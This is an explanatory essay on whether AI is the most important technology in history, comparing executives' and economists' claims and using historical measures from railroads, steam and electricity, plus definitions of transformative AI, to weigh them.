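# Is AI the Most Important Technology Ever? How to Reason About an Impact That Is Hard to Bound

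## The claim and what it says

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that people otherwise use their minds for, such as translating a letter, writing a computer program or proving a theorem. The best-known systems today are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and then produce new text. Since at least 2018, heads of technology companies, investors and some economists have claimed that AI will be the most important technology in history, ahead of electricity and even fire. People disagree sharply about this claim, partly because they expect different things of AI and partly, more than they tend to notice, because they interpret the claim differently.

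Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, gave the most famous version of the claim at Davos in January 2018. According to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018), he called AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on" and said he thought of it as more profound than electricity or fire. He made a weaker claim in a television interview that month, when, according to Android Authority, he called AI "one of the most important things that humanity is working on". Bloomberg's *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020) reported that he repeated the comparison at Davos two years later. He made it again on the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*, pointed out that he had been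 saying it for five years by then.

In 2025, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*), Pichai recalled having called AI the most profound technology humanity "will ever work on", and stood by it. This is a stronger claim than the one he made at Davos, which included "probably" and compared AI only with what people had worked on so far. "Will ever" also ranks AI above technologies nobody has invented yet, which is much harder to know. In the same answer, Pichai asked himself whether he was showing recency bias, the tendency to overrate what one is living through. He mentioned that after his own surgery, anaesthesia had seemed to him the greatest invention ever, but he still put AI first.

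Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrote in a 2023 essay on the firm's site that AI is "quite possibly the most important – and best – thing our civilization has ever created". He said it was "certainly" level with electricity and microchips and "probably" beyond them.

### How Charles Jones reworded it

The third statement comes from the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (2026). His January abstract for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* began with the claim that AI "will likely be the most important technology we have ever developed". His February lecture slides used the phrase "most transformative technology in our lifetime". He later rewrote the abstract to describe AI as likely "the most transformative technology of the modern era". The *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, where Taylor (2026) is managing editor, published that wording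 in the summer.

Jones's later claim is weaker mostly because it compares AI with fewer technologies. "Modern era" has no agreed starting date, but nobody would put fire, farming or writing in it. A reader who thinks farming did more to human life than AI ever will can accept the later claim but has to reject the earlier one. "In our lifetime" narrows the comparison further. Electric power reached most homes in rich countries before most people now living were born, so AI would mainly have to surpass the computer technologies that came later.

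The change of adjective affects the claim's meaning less, but the two words do differ. "Transformative" describes how much changes, while "important" also describes how much the change matters. A vaccine that saves millions of people is important even if it leaves their way of life much the same.

In January Jones asked what would happen if machines could do every task a human can do "but more cheaply"; his later abstract also leaves out the part about cost. Employers care about cost, since a machine that can do a job at ten times the wage will not change much.

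Jones gives no reason for the rewording in either abstract, so calling it a retreat would be a guess. A plausible reason is that his evidence, American income records since 1870, covers only the modern era. All three versions include the word "likely". In a passage of the article that Kling (2026) quotes, Jones also calls his perspective "inherently speculative" and expects it to prove wrong in many respects.

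### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Definitions vary, so a forecast about AGI is hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies one. Jones's standard of "every task a human can" is more demanding than AGI because it also includes physical work, done by robots.

A general-purpose technology has much room for improvement, spreads widely, serves many purposes and leads to further inventions in other fields, which economists call spillovers. Jones gives electricity, semiconductors and the internet as examples, and accepts that AI is "in some sense" only the latest of them. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is a much weaker claim than calling it the most important one.

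Economic growth is the yearly percentage rise in what an economy produces, often measured per person. Jones told an audience at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that American income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years (*AI and Economic Growth*, 2025). At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises nearly twentyfold in 150.

Growth can come from more workers, more machines and buildings, or better ways of using both. Economists estimate the last part by subtraction and call it total factor productivity:

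productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, and capital earns 40 per cent of income. Capital then accounts for 1.2 points of the growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 1.2 points that extra machines and workers do not explain. Economists treat this remainder as a rough measure of technical progress. It is rough because it also includes better management, measurement error and anything else they left out of the calculation.

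A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes and gives each one a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100 per cent. The expected value is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In an invented example, someone believes that AI has a 70 per cent chance of eventually raising world output by 2 per cent, a 25 per cent chance of raising it by 10 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance of raising it by 200 per cent. The expected gain is 1.4 + 2.5 + 10, or 13.9 per cent, and 10 of those percentage points come from an outcome this person thinks is very unlikely.

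This affects how to read the word "likely" in Jones's sentence. If electricity had raised output by 12 per cent on the same invented scale, the person in the example would give AI only a 5 per cent chance of beating it, but would still rank AI higher by expected value. "AI will probably be the biggest" and "AI has the biggest expected impact" are separate claims, and someone can consistently hold either without the other.

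### Already, by a date, eventually, or if

Two people who agree on what "important" means and on what AI must surpass can still be making different claims if they expect its impact at different times or under different conditions.

The claim could mean that AI has *already* had the largest impact of any technology. Hardly anyone says exactly this, but several people came near it in 2026. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the founders of the payments company Stripe have all said the singularity has begun. The singularity is a hypothesised turning point after which AI drives technological change faster than people can keep up. Stripe told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen 50 per cent in a year and that incorporations through its service for founding companies had more than doubled.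 Kahn also describes the 722 mathematical papers generated by an unreleased model that OpenAI put online in October.

These are striking things to happen in one year. But a claim that a turning point has begun is about direction and speed, so one can accept it and still think that AI's total effect so far is small next to that of electric light and motors. Economy-wide figures are consistent with that view. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects on the labour market to date as relatively muted, even though use of AI has grown fast. It adds that this fits equally well with the effects staying small and with their having barely started. The claim that AI is already the most important technology ever therefore looks false, but that tells us little about the future.

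Other speakers mean that AI will have the largest impact *by some date*. Jones, for example, compares what the internet changed between 1990 and 2020 with what AI will change between 2015 and 2045, and expects AI to change much more. He gives each technology thirty years, which is fairer than comparing a young technology with the whole record of an old one. In his San Francisco talk, he expected profound change over 25 years, but "not next five years necessarily".

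Whether the claim is true may depend on the date, since AI could fail to outrank electricity by 2030 and still do so by 2100. Taylor, discussing Jones's article on his own blog, the Conversable Economist (2026), accepts rapid progress in AI but still expects only a modest effect on total growth for a decade or two. Korinek and colleagues work through scenarios in which output in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, and they decline to assign probabilities to any of them.

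Pichai seems to be talking about AI's eventual impact. Fridman had asked him how AI would rank when people write the history of our time a thousand years from now, and Pichai answered in terms of the impact AI will "end up having". No one can point to a date by which such a claim has plainly failed, because its defender can always ask for more time. It could still be wrong, since AI could stall for good or some later invention could overtake it. But evidence from any one year barely affects how likely it is to be true, so it is a poor guide to what anyone should do this decade.

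Finally, the *conditional* claim is that AI would have the largest impact if it reached a stated capability. Jones's question about machines that can do every human task is of this kind. A conditional claim can be true even if the condition is never met, so doubts about whether AGI is near do not count against it. The claim is weaker if there is reason to think that even very capable machines would change less than people suppose.

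Much of the disagreement among experts is about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that different beliefs about this accounted for more of the variation in experts' economic forecasts than different beliefs about how fast AI will progress.

Moving from the conditional claim to a dated one requires multiplying two probabilities, a step people often skip. Suppose someone puts a 50 per cent chance on AI being able to do every human task by 2045 and, given that, a 90 per cent chance that it has by then had a larger impact than any earlier technology. This route alone gives the dated claim a 45 per cent chance, which is too low to call it "likely". AI might also have a larger impact than electricity without matching people at everything, and such routes could raise the probability, but the speaker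 has to argue for them separately.

### Importance is not benefit

Andreessen's phrase "most important – and best" makes two claims that need separate arguments. One could argue strongly that a technology that killed most of humanity was the most important ever, but not that it was the best. Jones separates importance from benefit. He told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that AI "could be more important than electricity or the internet" and might also be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In his later abstract, he gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

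Pichai's comparison with fire in the 2018 television interview also covered both benefits and harms. Fire "kills people, too", he said, and people had to learn to overcome its downsides. CNN's *Google CEO* (2018) reports that at Davos he also wanted countries to agree to demilitarise AI. That is a reasonable thing to want if he thinks the technology matters enormously and doesn't assume it will turn out well.

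Economic output can understate a technology's benefits as well as its dangers. Taylor suggests that better health from AI, perhaps decades of it for people now alive, could matter more for human well-being than anything AI does to total growth. If so, someone who looked only at output would underrate AI, just as they would underrate a weapon that nobody had yet fired.

### What the speakers gain

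Most of the people who make this claim benefit if others believe it. Pichai runs Google, which sells AI and, according to Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, is a major investor in Anthropic, another AI developer; Google's cloud business had grown 82 per cent in the latest quarter. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and he wrote his essay to oppose new restrictions on AI. In December 2026 Altman predicted that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), he was speaking at a conference held by Amazon's cloud division, which expanded its partnership with OpenAI at the event.

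Jones also has a stake in the claim, though a smaller one. Belief in it draws attention and funding to economists who study AI, and the scenario paper he co-wrote in September 2026 is a working paper of the Anthropic Institute.

None of this shows that the claim is false. A statement is evidence to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to make it if it were untrue. If a chief executive would call his product historic either way, hearing him do so is no reason to raise or lower one's estimate that it is. Andreessen suggests that people who are paid to spread alarm about AI probably have selfish motives, but he concedes that impugning their motives is not enough and that their arguments need an answer on their merits. The same applies to investors who spread enthusiasm.

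Speakers may also have a stake in AI because they believe in it. Pichai told Big Technology that Google forgoes cloud revenue in the short term so that its researchers have enough computing power, which suggests that he means what he says about AI, though he could still be wrong. Remarks that go against a speaker's interest or habits deserve more weight. In the same interview Pichai said the industry was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. He had told Fridman that AI's capacity for self-improvement was one reason he ranked it first, so he was admitting that one of his own reasons depends on something still some way off. Jones told his San Francisco audience that a career spent studying the steady 2 per cent line would, if anything, bias him towards expecting little from AI. He had nevertheless come to expect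 a lot, and his view deserves more weight than a chief executive's enthusiasm, though it is still one economist's judgement.

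## How to measure the importance of a technology

Ranking AI above electricity requires a measure of importance. Economists and historians use several, and their results differ even for railways and steam engines, whose effects nobody has to forecast. Estimates of what railways added to the American economy in 1890 run from under 3 per cent to 27 per cent.

### What each measure counts

Economists often estimate how much a technology added to the growth of output per worker. They add the effect of workers getting more of the new equipment to the effect of the equipment getting cheaper or better, weighting each by its share of the economy. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) points out that this method, called growth accounting, gives a gross figure because it ignores what people would otherwise have done with the money. It also omits spillovers, unless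 someone estimates them separately, and benefits that the national accounts don't record, such as a quicker journey to work.

Social savings compare a technology with its next best alternative. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines them as the extra amount society would have to pay to do, without the innovation, exactly what it did with it:

social savings = (old cost − new cost) × quantity used after the innovation

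If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise have cost them $10, the social saving is $2 million. This calculation assumes that people would have bought just as much at $10, which is roughly true of antibiotics but not of most things.

Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, avoids this assumption. Leunig considers it the best-founded economic measure of welfare. In his example, people spend the same total on a product whatever its price. When the price falls by 10 per cent, the gain in consumer surplus is 95 per cent of the social saving, but when it falls by 90 per cent, the gain is only 26 per cent. If the price falls to a hundredth of its original level, his formula gives less than 5 per cent. Someone may ask a chatbot for thirty drafts of a letter but would never have paid a secretary to write them all. Valuing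 every draft at the secretary's rate could exaggerate the benefit more than twentyfold.

With ordinary demand, consumer surplus gives the smallest figure for a technology, social savings gives a larger one, and growth accounting, according to Leunig, gives the largest. All three methods are poor at measuring harm to people who never bought the technology.

Other measures don't rely on prices. Long-run records of health, income and power cover more of what people care about, but they can't show which technology caused a change. Counting the later inventions a technology made possible gives credit to technologies like glass, which led to microscopes and telescopes, but the result depends on what counts as one invention and how many steps to follow. Another measure is destructive potential, which includes damage that hasn't happened yet and so requires an estimate of how likely that damage is.

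### Fogel's railroads

Wide adoption shows that a technology is better than its rivals, but not how much better. Historians used to treat the railroad as indispensable to nineteenth-century American growth. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, the economist Robert Fogel (1962) accepted that railroads had taken most of the nation's freight from canals and rivers, but pointed out that they could have done this by being only slightly cheaper.

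Fogel therefore compared the cost of shipping farm goods in 1890 with what it would have cost to ship them between the same places without railroads. For long-distance trade from the Midwest to the East and South, he studied wheat, corn, beef and pork on a sample of 30 of the 825 possible routes between cities. He added the cost of lost cargoes, slower journeys and canals that froze in winter to the price of water transport. The economic historian Lance Davis reports that the saving from railroads came to 0.6 per cent of gross national product (GNP), the total income of a country's residents. Davis also notes a flaw in the method: Fogel assumed which routes would be cheapest and never computed them.

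For short trips between farms and nearby markets, the alternative to rail was often a horse-drawn wagon, which cost far more. Some farmers would have given up their land before paying that much. Fogel used the value of this land, plus some indirect costs, to estimate a loss of 2.1 per cent of GNP. Adding the long-distance loss gives 2.7 per cent, the figure later economists tend to quote. He also identified 5,000 miles of canals that would have been worth digging in a country without railroads. With these canals and better roads, the estimated loss on short trips fell to about 1 per cent. Leunig reports that Fogel's most generous estimate for all freight was 4.7 per cent.

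Davis summarises the result as a three-month delay, meaning that without railroads Americans would have reached the income level of 1 January 1890 by 31 March. This seems too short. At 2 per cent growth a year, income rises by half a per cent in three months, which fits the estimate for long-distance trade alone. A loss of 2.7 per cent would be more than a year's growth.

The choice of alternative affects the answer even more. Leunig notes that if wagons had been the only alternative to railways, Fogel's data would have implied a social saving of more than a third of national income. Fogel's first estimate for long-distance farm trade, with canals available, was about 1 per cent.

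Fogel wanted an upper bound on the railroads' contribution, so that if they looked dispensable even on generous assumptions, he could conclude that they were. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) argue in *Growth Off the Rails* that his estimate was not an upper bound. Using county census records, they found that manufacturers spent on average about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue. They infer that many were producing too little, perhaps because they couldn't borrow enough, so an extra dollar spent on production would have brought in more than a dollar. Railroads encouraged these places to expand production, and Fogel's method left out the resulting gain.

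Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that, with the same population, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 per cent lower without railroads, on top of Fogel's 2.7 per cent. If the population could also have been smaller, because fewer immigrants would have come, the loss rises to 27 per cent. This calculation holds each worker's well-being constant, so the 27 per cent is a loss only if one cares about the size of the American economy rather than how well people live. Their inference that factories were producing too little also depends on assuming that doubling a factory's inputs would have doubled its output. Still, their argument shows that a technology can matter a good deal more than the cost of replacing it suggests.

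### Steam's late and modest contribution

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and popular histories often put steam at the centre of the industrial revolution. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) uses growth accounting to estimate how much steam contributed to British productivity between 1760 and 1910.

Steam power spread slowly because for a long time it wasn't cheap. In 1830 it supplied about 160,000 horsepower, only as much as water did. A horsepower of steam cost a typical Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Engineers then learned to build safe high-pressure engines, which burned much less coal, and the cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

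Between 1850 and 1870, when steam contributed most to growth, stationary steam engines earned 1.2 per cent of national income and horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year. Multiplying the two gives the contribution from having more engines, 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points. Railways, which Crafts includes because they ran on steam, added 0.26, bringing the total to 0.38 points a year. The total was only 0.01 or 0.02 before 1830, 0.20 between 1830 and 1850, and 0.21 after 1870. Crafts's working paper puts the lag between Watt's engine and its main effect at about eighty years, while the abstract of the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak at about a hundred.

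These numbers look tiny partly because the whole economy was growing slowly. In his 2001 paper, which uses slightly different data, Crafts credits steam with 0.26 percentage points a year between 1830 and 1860, almost a quarter of the growth in income per person. The yearly gains also add up. His 2003 estimates imply that steam raised British output per worker by more than a fifth over the full 150 years.

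These estimates leave out spillovers, which Crafts thinks were negligible before 1850 because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power, and Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals. Later engines ran more smoothly and may have helped manufacturers build larger factories closer together. So the finding that steam had little effect before 1830 looks fairly secure, but the estimates for later years may be too low.

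On the same measure, computers and telecommunications added 0.68 points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, well above steam's contribution at its peak. Yet economists at the time complained that they couldn't find computers in the productivity statistics. A measure that ranks the office computers of the 1980s above the railway age is probably missing something, though steam may have mattered less than its reputation suggests.

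### Muehlhauser's six series

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser started with human lives and worked back to what changed them. He chose six measures of well-being and power that he could track from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE.

| Series | Before about 1800 | Afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Probably 25 to 30 years | About 36 years above the pre-industrial peak by 2000 | The early line reflects historians' general view, not yearly data |
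| Income per person, in 1990 dollars | Roughly 90 to 200 | 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900, 6,539 in 2000 | Early figures are very rough |
| Extreme poverty | Nearly everyone | A large fall | Proper estimates begin in 1820 |
| Energy captured per person | A very slow rise | A steep rise | Covers only the leading regions of East and West |
| War-making capacity | Small changes by later standards | A steep rise | One historian's scores, for the same leading regions |
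| Political freedom, as the share of people in democracies | Close to zero | A steep rise | The dataset starts in 1800 |

Soon after 1800, five of the six trends improve sharply, and the sixth, weapons, rises sharply. Muehlhauser finds no other change of similar size in recorded history. By his estimates, the Black Death killed nearly 10 per cent of the world's population but did not permanently change any of these trends. Farming may have changed life as much, but it began before written records.

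Income per person varied by a factor of about two over nearly three thousand years and then rose more than thirtyfold in two hundred. Steady growth can also look flat and then steep on an ordinary chart, but it would not produce these figures. A break this large would remain even if the early figures were badly wrong. The six series are less independent than they might seem, because richer countries can buy better health, more energy and bigger armies. Muehlhauser also found no usable long-run data on happiness or social ties, and he gave up an attempt to chart slavery, which he thought might have been the best measure of political freedom.

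The biggest caveat is that Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the break, which he says is "quite plausibly wrong". Even if the assumption is right, the industrial revolution wasn't a single technology, and on Crafts's figures steam had barely affected British productivity when the curves began to bend. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), Crafts suggests that the most important change was "the 'invention of a new method of invention'", which sped up technical progress in the long run. If so, the largest break on record came from a change in how people invented things, not from any single machine. Crafts thinks AI could have a similar effect if it makes research more productive.

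### Four technologies in four orders

The table below ranks steam, electricity, synthetic fertiliser and nuclear weapons on four measures, with 1 as the highest. Only the ranking of steam against electricity on productivity rests on comparable estimates. The other rankings are rough judgements, and a reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Technology | Productivity growth | Lives sustained | Later inventions | Destructive potential |
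|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Electricity | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Synthetic fertiliser | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Crafts's 2001 paper estimates that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth between 1899 and 1929, and 0.98 in the 1920s, once factories had reorganised around electric motors. Both figures include spillovers, but his figures for steam don't. Without spillovers, electricity's contribution over the thirty years drops to about 0.36 points, slightly less than steam's in its best two decades. Crafts also calculates that a generous allowance for spillovers would bring steam's contribution between 1830 and 1860 to about 0.46 points. Electricity probably still ranks first on productivity, but only by a small margin.

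Fertiliser ranks low on productivity because farming is a small part of a rich economy. Yet by common rough estimates, food grown with synthetic nitrogen sustains about half the people now alive. Farming's share of output is small partly because food is cheap and plentiful, so fertiliser's success makes its contribution look smaller in the national accounts. Nuclear weapons come last on productivity because they use up resources and produce nothing that households buy. They also come last on lives sustained, unless they prevented a third world war. If they did, they might rank near the top, but we can't rerun history to find out.

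Electricity led to telecommunications and computing, while steam led to railways and steamships. Nuclear weapons rank above fertiliser for later inventions, but that order could almost as easily be reversed. Fertiliser ranks second for destruction because ammonia is used to make both fertiliser and explosives.

Electricity ranks above steam on everything except destruction, so most people would agree that it mattered more, however they weight the measures. Electricity and fertiliser are harder to rank, because the answer depends on how much one values output relative to survival. Anyone who calls AI the most important technology would need to defend a particular set of weights if it led only on productivity, but not if it came first on every measure.

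### The credit problem

A ranking of technologies by the later inventions they made possible depends on how many indirect effects are counted. Steam engines drove many of the early electric generators, and many power stations still use steam turbines. If steam is credited with everything that electricity made possible, it ranks above electricity. By the same rule, fire ranks above steam, because steam engines needed iron and ironworkers needed fire.

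Fire and writing made possible nearly everything that came later, including AI. Language models learn from written text and run on chips that can't be made without furnaces. If an invention gets full credit for every later technology that depends on it, AI can never overtake writing, because any benefit from AI raises writing's score by the same amount.

Dividing credit equally among the inventions that a gain requires avoids double counting, but it always ranks writing above AI if the gains are positive. Suppose a gain of 100 requires two inventions. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so each appears to be worth 100, for a total of 200. Giving each 50 corrects the total. But every gain that requires AI also requires writing, so writing receives an equal share of those gains, plus shares of gains that don't involve AI.

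Counting only direct effects, on the other hand, would understate the importance of a technology like electricity. People wanted light, motors and telephones, and hardly anyone had a use for electric current by itself.

A better reply is to measure only how much an invention changes the course of events after it arrives, taking everything people already had as the starting point. Writing then gets credit for what it changed when it was new, and AI for how far events depart from the path they would have taken without it. The comparison also needs a time limit, because with unlimited time AI itself becomes one of writing's effects. Jones's thirty-year periods are one way to set the limit.

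Any time limit favours some technologies over others. Steam added almost nothing to British productivity in the first sixty years after Watt's engine, so a thirty-year window would miss its effect, while a hundred-year window would include its peak. Fire and writing spread so slowly that either window would capture very little of their effect. AI could therefore rank first over thirty years mainly because it spread faster, which is a real difference but matters less than changing human life more in total.

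Looking for bends also misses inventions that keep an existing trend going. American income per person stayed on its 2 per cent growth trend as both electricity and computers arrived. If growth would have faded without them, they mattered enormously but left no bend. Muehlhauser doubts a related possibility, that past disasters prevented some great improvement that was about to happen. He argues that an industrial revolution needed many conditions at once, and notes that Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in antiquity without starting one. This is a fair argument about the ancient world, but it gives much less reason to dismiss the idea that electricity kept modern growth from slowing.

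### The replacement problem

Any estimate of what would have happened without an invention depends on what we assume people would have used instead. Fogel, for example, compared railroads with canals. Crafts reports G. N. von Tunzelmann's estimate that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower without Watt's steam engine. Mills could have kept using water power, and mines could have kept their older engines.

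Sometimes someone else would have invented the same thing. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876. Suppose that an invention is worth 1 per cent of output every year and that a rival would have made it five years later. The inventor's counterfactual impact is then about 5 per cent of one year's output, even if people use the invention for centuries.

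An inventor's impact seems to differ from a technology's. Pichai compared AI with fire, and that comparison is no weaker if another company would have built the same systems a year later. But the impact of a technology then depends on how broadly one defines it. Without Watt's engine, people would still have had other steam engines, and without any steam engines they would have had water wheels and perhaps an earlier petrol engine. A broader category has fewer substitutes, so its impact is larger. "AI" is a very broad category, so comparing it with one model of steam engine would be unfair. One could also treat AI as the latest stage of computing, much as high-pressure engines were a later stage of steam, and attribute its impact to computing.

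Who invents a technology first can matter a great deal, even if someone else would have invented it soon after. If Germany had built an atomic bomb a few years before the United States, that could have decided the Second World War. Multiplying a technology's yearly benefit by how long it would have been delayed without its inventor misses this effect.

The replacement problem is hardest for the oldest inventions. Fogel could estimate the cost of using canals because engineers had already built many of them, but nobody can make a similar estimate for a human history without fire or writing. Someone who claims that AI will outrank every technology since steam can at least draw on estimates like those of Fogel and Crafts, but no comparable estimate exists for fire.

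## Levels of transformation and what forecasters expect

Nobody can calculate social savings or productivity growth for the AI of 2040, so forecasters tend to compare it with past events, saying, for example, that it will be as big as electricity or the industrial revolution. Such a forecast is hard to interpret unless the forecaster explains what matching those events would involve.

### Karnofsky's definition

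*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Holden Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky set this very high bar while helping a large philanthropic funder choose its causes. He asked what the highest imaginable impact of each cause was, even if that impact was unlikely. For American policy, he thought of reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he looked to the most significant developments in history, which he took to be those two revolutions.

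Karnofsky accepted that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing a technology that later gets most of the credit for such a transition.
- They could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people.
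- A technology that itself consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main cause of such a transition.

The description about jobs concerns what AI can do, so a system that could do most jobs would qualify before any employer had used it. Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other. Someone who uses the description about jobs to predict transformative AI still needs to argue that employers would adopt it and that this would change the world as much as farming did.

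Transformative AI doesn't require a humanlike mind, or even AGI. AI that greatly sped up a few important sciences could qualify, even if it were useless at most other things. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more.

His employer, Open Philanthropy, later explained that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. They had heard that AI would bring a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a much smaller change. To show how large a change it meant, the organisation pointed to the break after 1800 in Muehlhauser's six series.

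In a footnote, Open Philanthropy added that it did not necessarily expect the full impact within a few decades, but thought AI might make that impact more or less inevitable in that time. Similarly, by 1810 the industrial revolution may already have been bound to transform the world, though most of its effects had yet to happen. Most people's incomes in 1810 would have shown little sign of the coming change. If AI follows the same pattern, its impact could be settled years before economists see much evidence of it in their data.

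### Three levels of transformation

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quoted Pichai's comparison of AI with fire and electricity and asked what it would mean for the comparison to be true. They found four definitions of transformative AI in use, all somewhat ambiguous, and proposed three levels of transformation to replace them.

All three levels require a practically irreversible change in the course of human life and progress. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible if, once it has happened, no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. Irreversibility alone doesn't make a change important. The QWERTY keyboard dates from 1878 and is very hard to replace, but the world would be much the same with another arrangement of keys. They therefore also consider breadth (how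 many aspects of life a change affects) and extremity (how large the change is for its time).

*Narrowly transformative* AI would irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education. *Transformative* AI would irreversibly change most important aspects of life, and one sign of it would be a widespread rise in productivity. *Radically transformative* AI would also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends previously thought irreversible.

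Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative AI". For Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, AI needs only to match the impact of electricity to count as transformative. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore give transformative AI an 80 per cent chance and a 20 per cent chance, depending on which definition they use.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use nuclear weapons as their example of narrow transformation. The change is irreversible because people would still know how to build the weapons even if every government dismantled its warheads. Its effects have mostly been confined to war and relations between states. But the definitions refer to AI with the potential to cause a change, since nobody can be sure in advance what a new technology will do. Nuclear weapons have the potential to destroy most cities on Earth,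 which would affect every part of life and sharply lower most measures of well-being. Judged by their potential, they would belong at the radical level too. Judging AI by what it might do and older technologies by what they have done makes AI look more important.

Electricity is both irreversible and broad. Getting rid of it would probably kill a great many people, because hospitals and trade depend on it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not call it radically transformative because it did not, by itself, change the measures of human well-being as much as the industrial revolution did. This may understate electricity's importance, since it could have kept growth going without changing the trend. AI could likewise sustain growth for another century and still not count as radically transformative.

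The industrial revolution meets all three criteria, but it was not a single technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence, and no consensus among scholars, that any one technology has ever caused a change this large. Historians disagree about how much even steam, the obvious candidate, mattered. Radical change seems to have come from groups of technologies, perhaps combined with social conditions.

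If they are right, radically transformative AI would do something that neither steam nor electricity did alone. That may not make it the most important technology ever, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also suggest that AI is less a single technology than a method that produces a group of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. If all of these count as AI, the fair comparison is with the whole set of inventions behind the industrial revolution, and matching that set would make AI only equally important. Farming is hard to classify because it could count as either a single technology or a large collection of methods for growing crops and raising animals.

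Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought existing AI could be narrowly transformative if governments used it widely for surveillance or built swarms of armed drones. They thought software that people could operate in ordinary language might be one way to reach the electricity level. Such software is now in everyday use, but a broad rise in productivity hasn't clearly followed. They associated the radical level with systems that could together do most economically relevant tasks, or automate substantial parts of science.

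### Silver's Technological Richter Scale

The American forecaster Nate Silver proposed a finer scale in his book *On the Edge* (2024). The blogger Zvi quotes Silver's description at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Silver rates inventions from 1, a half-formed thought in the shower, to 10. Level 5 covers products that lead a small category, such as the best-selling windscreen wipers. The levels relevant to AI start at 6.

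| Level | What it means | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Disrupts its own field and has some effects beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0), microwave ovens, video recorders (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disrupting the whole of society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
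| 9 | Permanently changed the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Begins a new epoch and alters the fate of the planet | Humans becoming the dominant species, or AI taking that position from them |

Silver borrowed two features from the earthquake scale. Each level is ten times as powerful as the one below it, and inventions become rarer as their level rises, just as there are about ten magnitude 6 earthquakes for every magnitude 7. The rarity rule fits Level 10 fairly well, since humans became dominant about twelve thousand years ago and nothing comparable has happened since. It fits Level 8 less well, because electric power, cars and the internet all spread within little more than a century. If there were ten inventions like electricity for every one like fire, and each mattered a tenth as much, then all the Level 8 inventions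 together would, strangely, be exactly as important as all the Level 9 ones.

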